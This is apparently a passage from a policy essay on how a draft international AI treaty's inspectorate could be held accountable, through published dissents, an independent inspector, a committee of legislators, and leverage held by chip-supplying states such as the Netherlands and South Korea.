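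The best argument against fixed release dates is that a successful treaty would keep old secrets dangerous for longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, developers would need about 59,000 times less computing, and the ministry's training methods would be obsolete. But the draft treaty bans the research that produces these improvements. If the ban worked, the methods might still be dangerous when the file opened. The fixed date should therefore apply to the inspectors' reasoning and correspondence, and reviewers should decide separately when to release training code.

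The inspectorate could let anyone who had worked on a case attach a written dissent to its report, and publish the dissent with sensitive details removed. Reports would take longer, and managers would have to answer objections they considered foolish. A guilty state would also quote the dissent to discredit a correct finding. That is a serious drawback, but the OPCW's experience over Douma suggests that suppressing a dissent can help such a state even more.

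An independent inspector could read every file, interview staff and publish conclusions about the inspectorate's work without the director's permission. Under the draft treaty, the conference of all members, which meets every three years, would be the natural body to appoint this person, since the council chooses the director-general. The new office would give spies another target. Hosts would also object to someone they could not control deciding what to publish, and some might refuse to join. The treaty could reduce that risk by limiting the reports to the inspectors' conduct. For example, a report could state that "the team accepted the manager's explanation without checking the network logs", from which the public would learn a great deal about the inspectorate but almost nothing about the defence ministry. Of the six provisions, this one would most help states without strong intelligence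 services, because they could read the same report as everyone else.

A committee of security-cleared legislators from several countries would need its own engineers, secure rooms and a way for rival countries to accept each other's security checks. It would also need power over the director-general's budget or appointment, or it could only ask questions. The strongest objection is that some members would not be independent of their governments. China's legislature does not control the Communist Party, so its delegates could hardly challenge Beijing, and any country's delegates might pass secrets to their government. The committee could reduce the risk of leaks by reading inspection arrangements and the independent inspector's full reports but not raw evidence, though it would then rely on the inspector to find problems.

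Governments would have to settle these provisions before they signed. Under the draft, only the Executive Council can adopt amendments, and it must do so unanimously, so either the United States or China could later block a new check on the inspectorate. Some other states have bargaining power because the treaty depends on tracking chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three producers of the fast memory those chips need are South Korean. The Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to let the inspectorate into these companies' factories until the treaty provided for an independent inspector. Uruguay would benefit from that bargain only if the inspector's reports were public.
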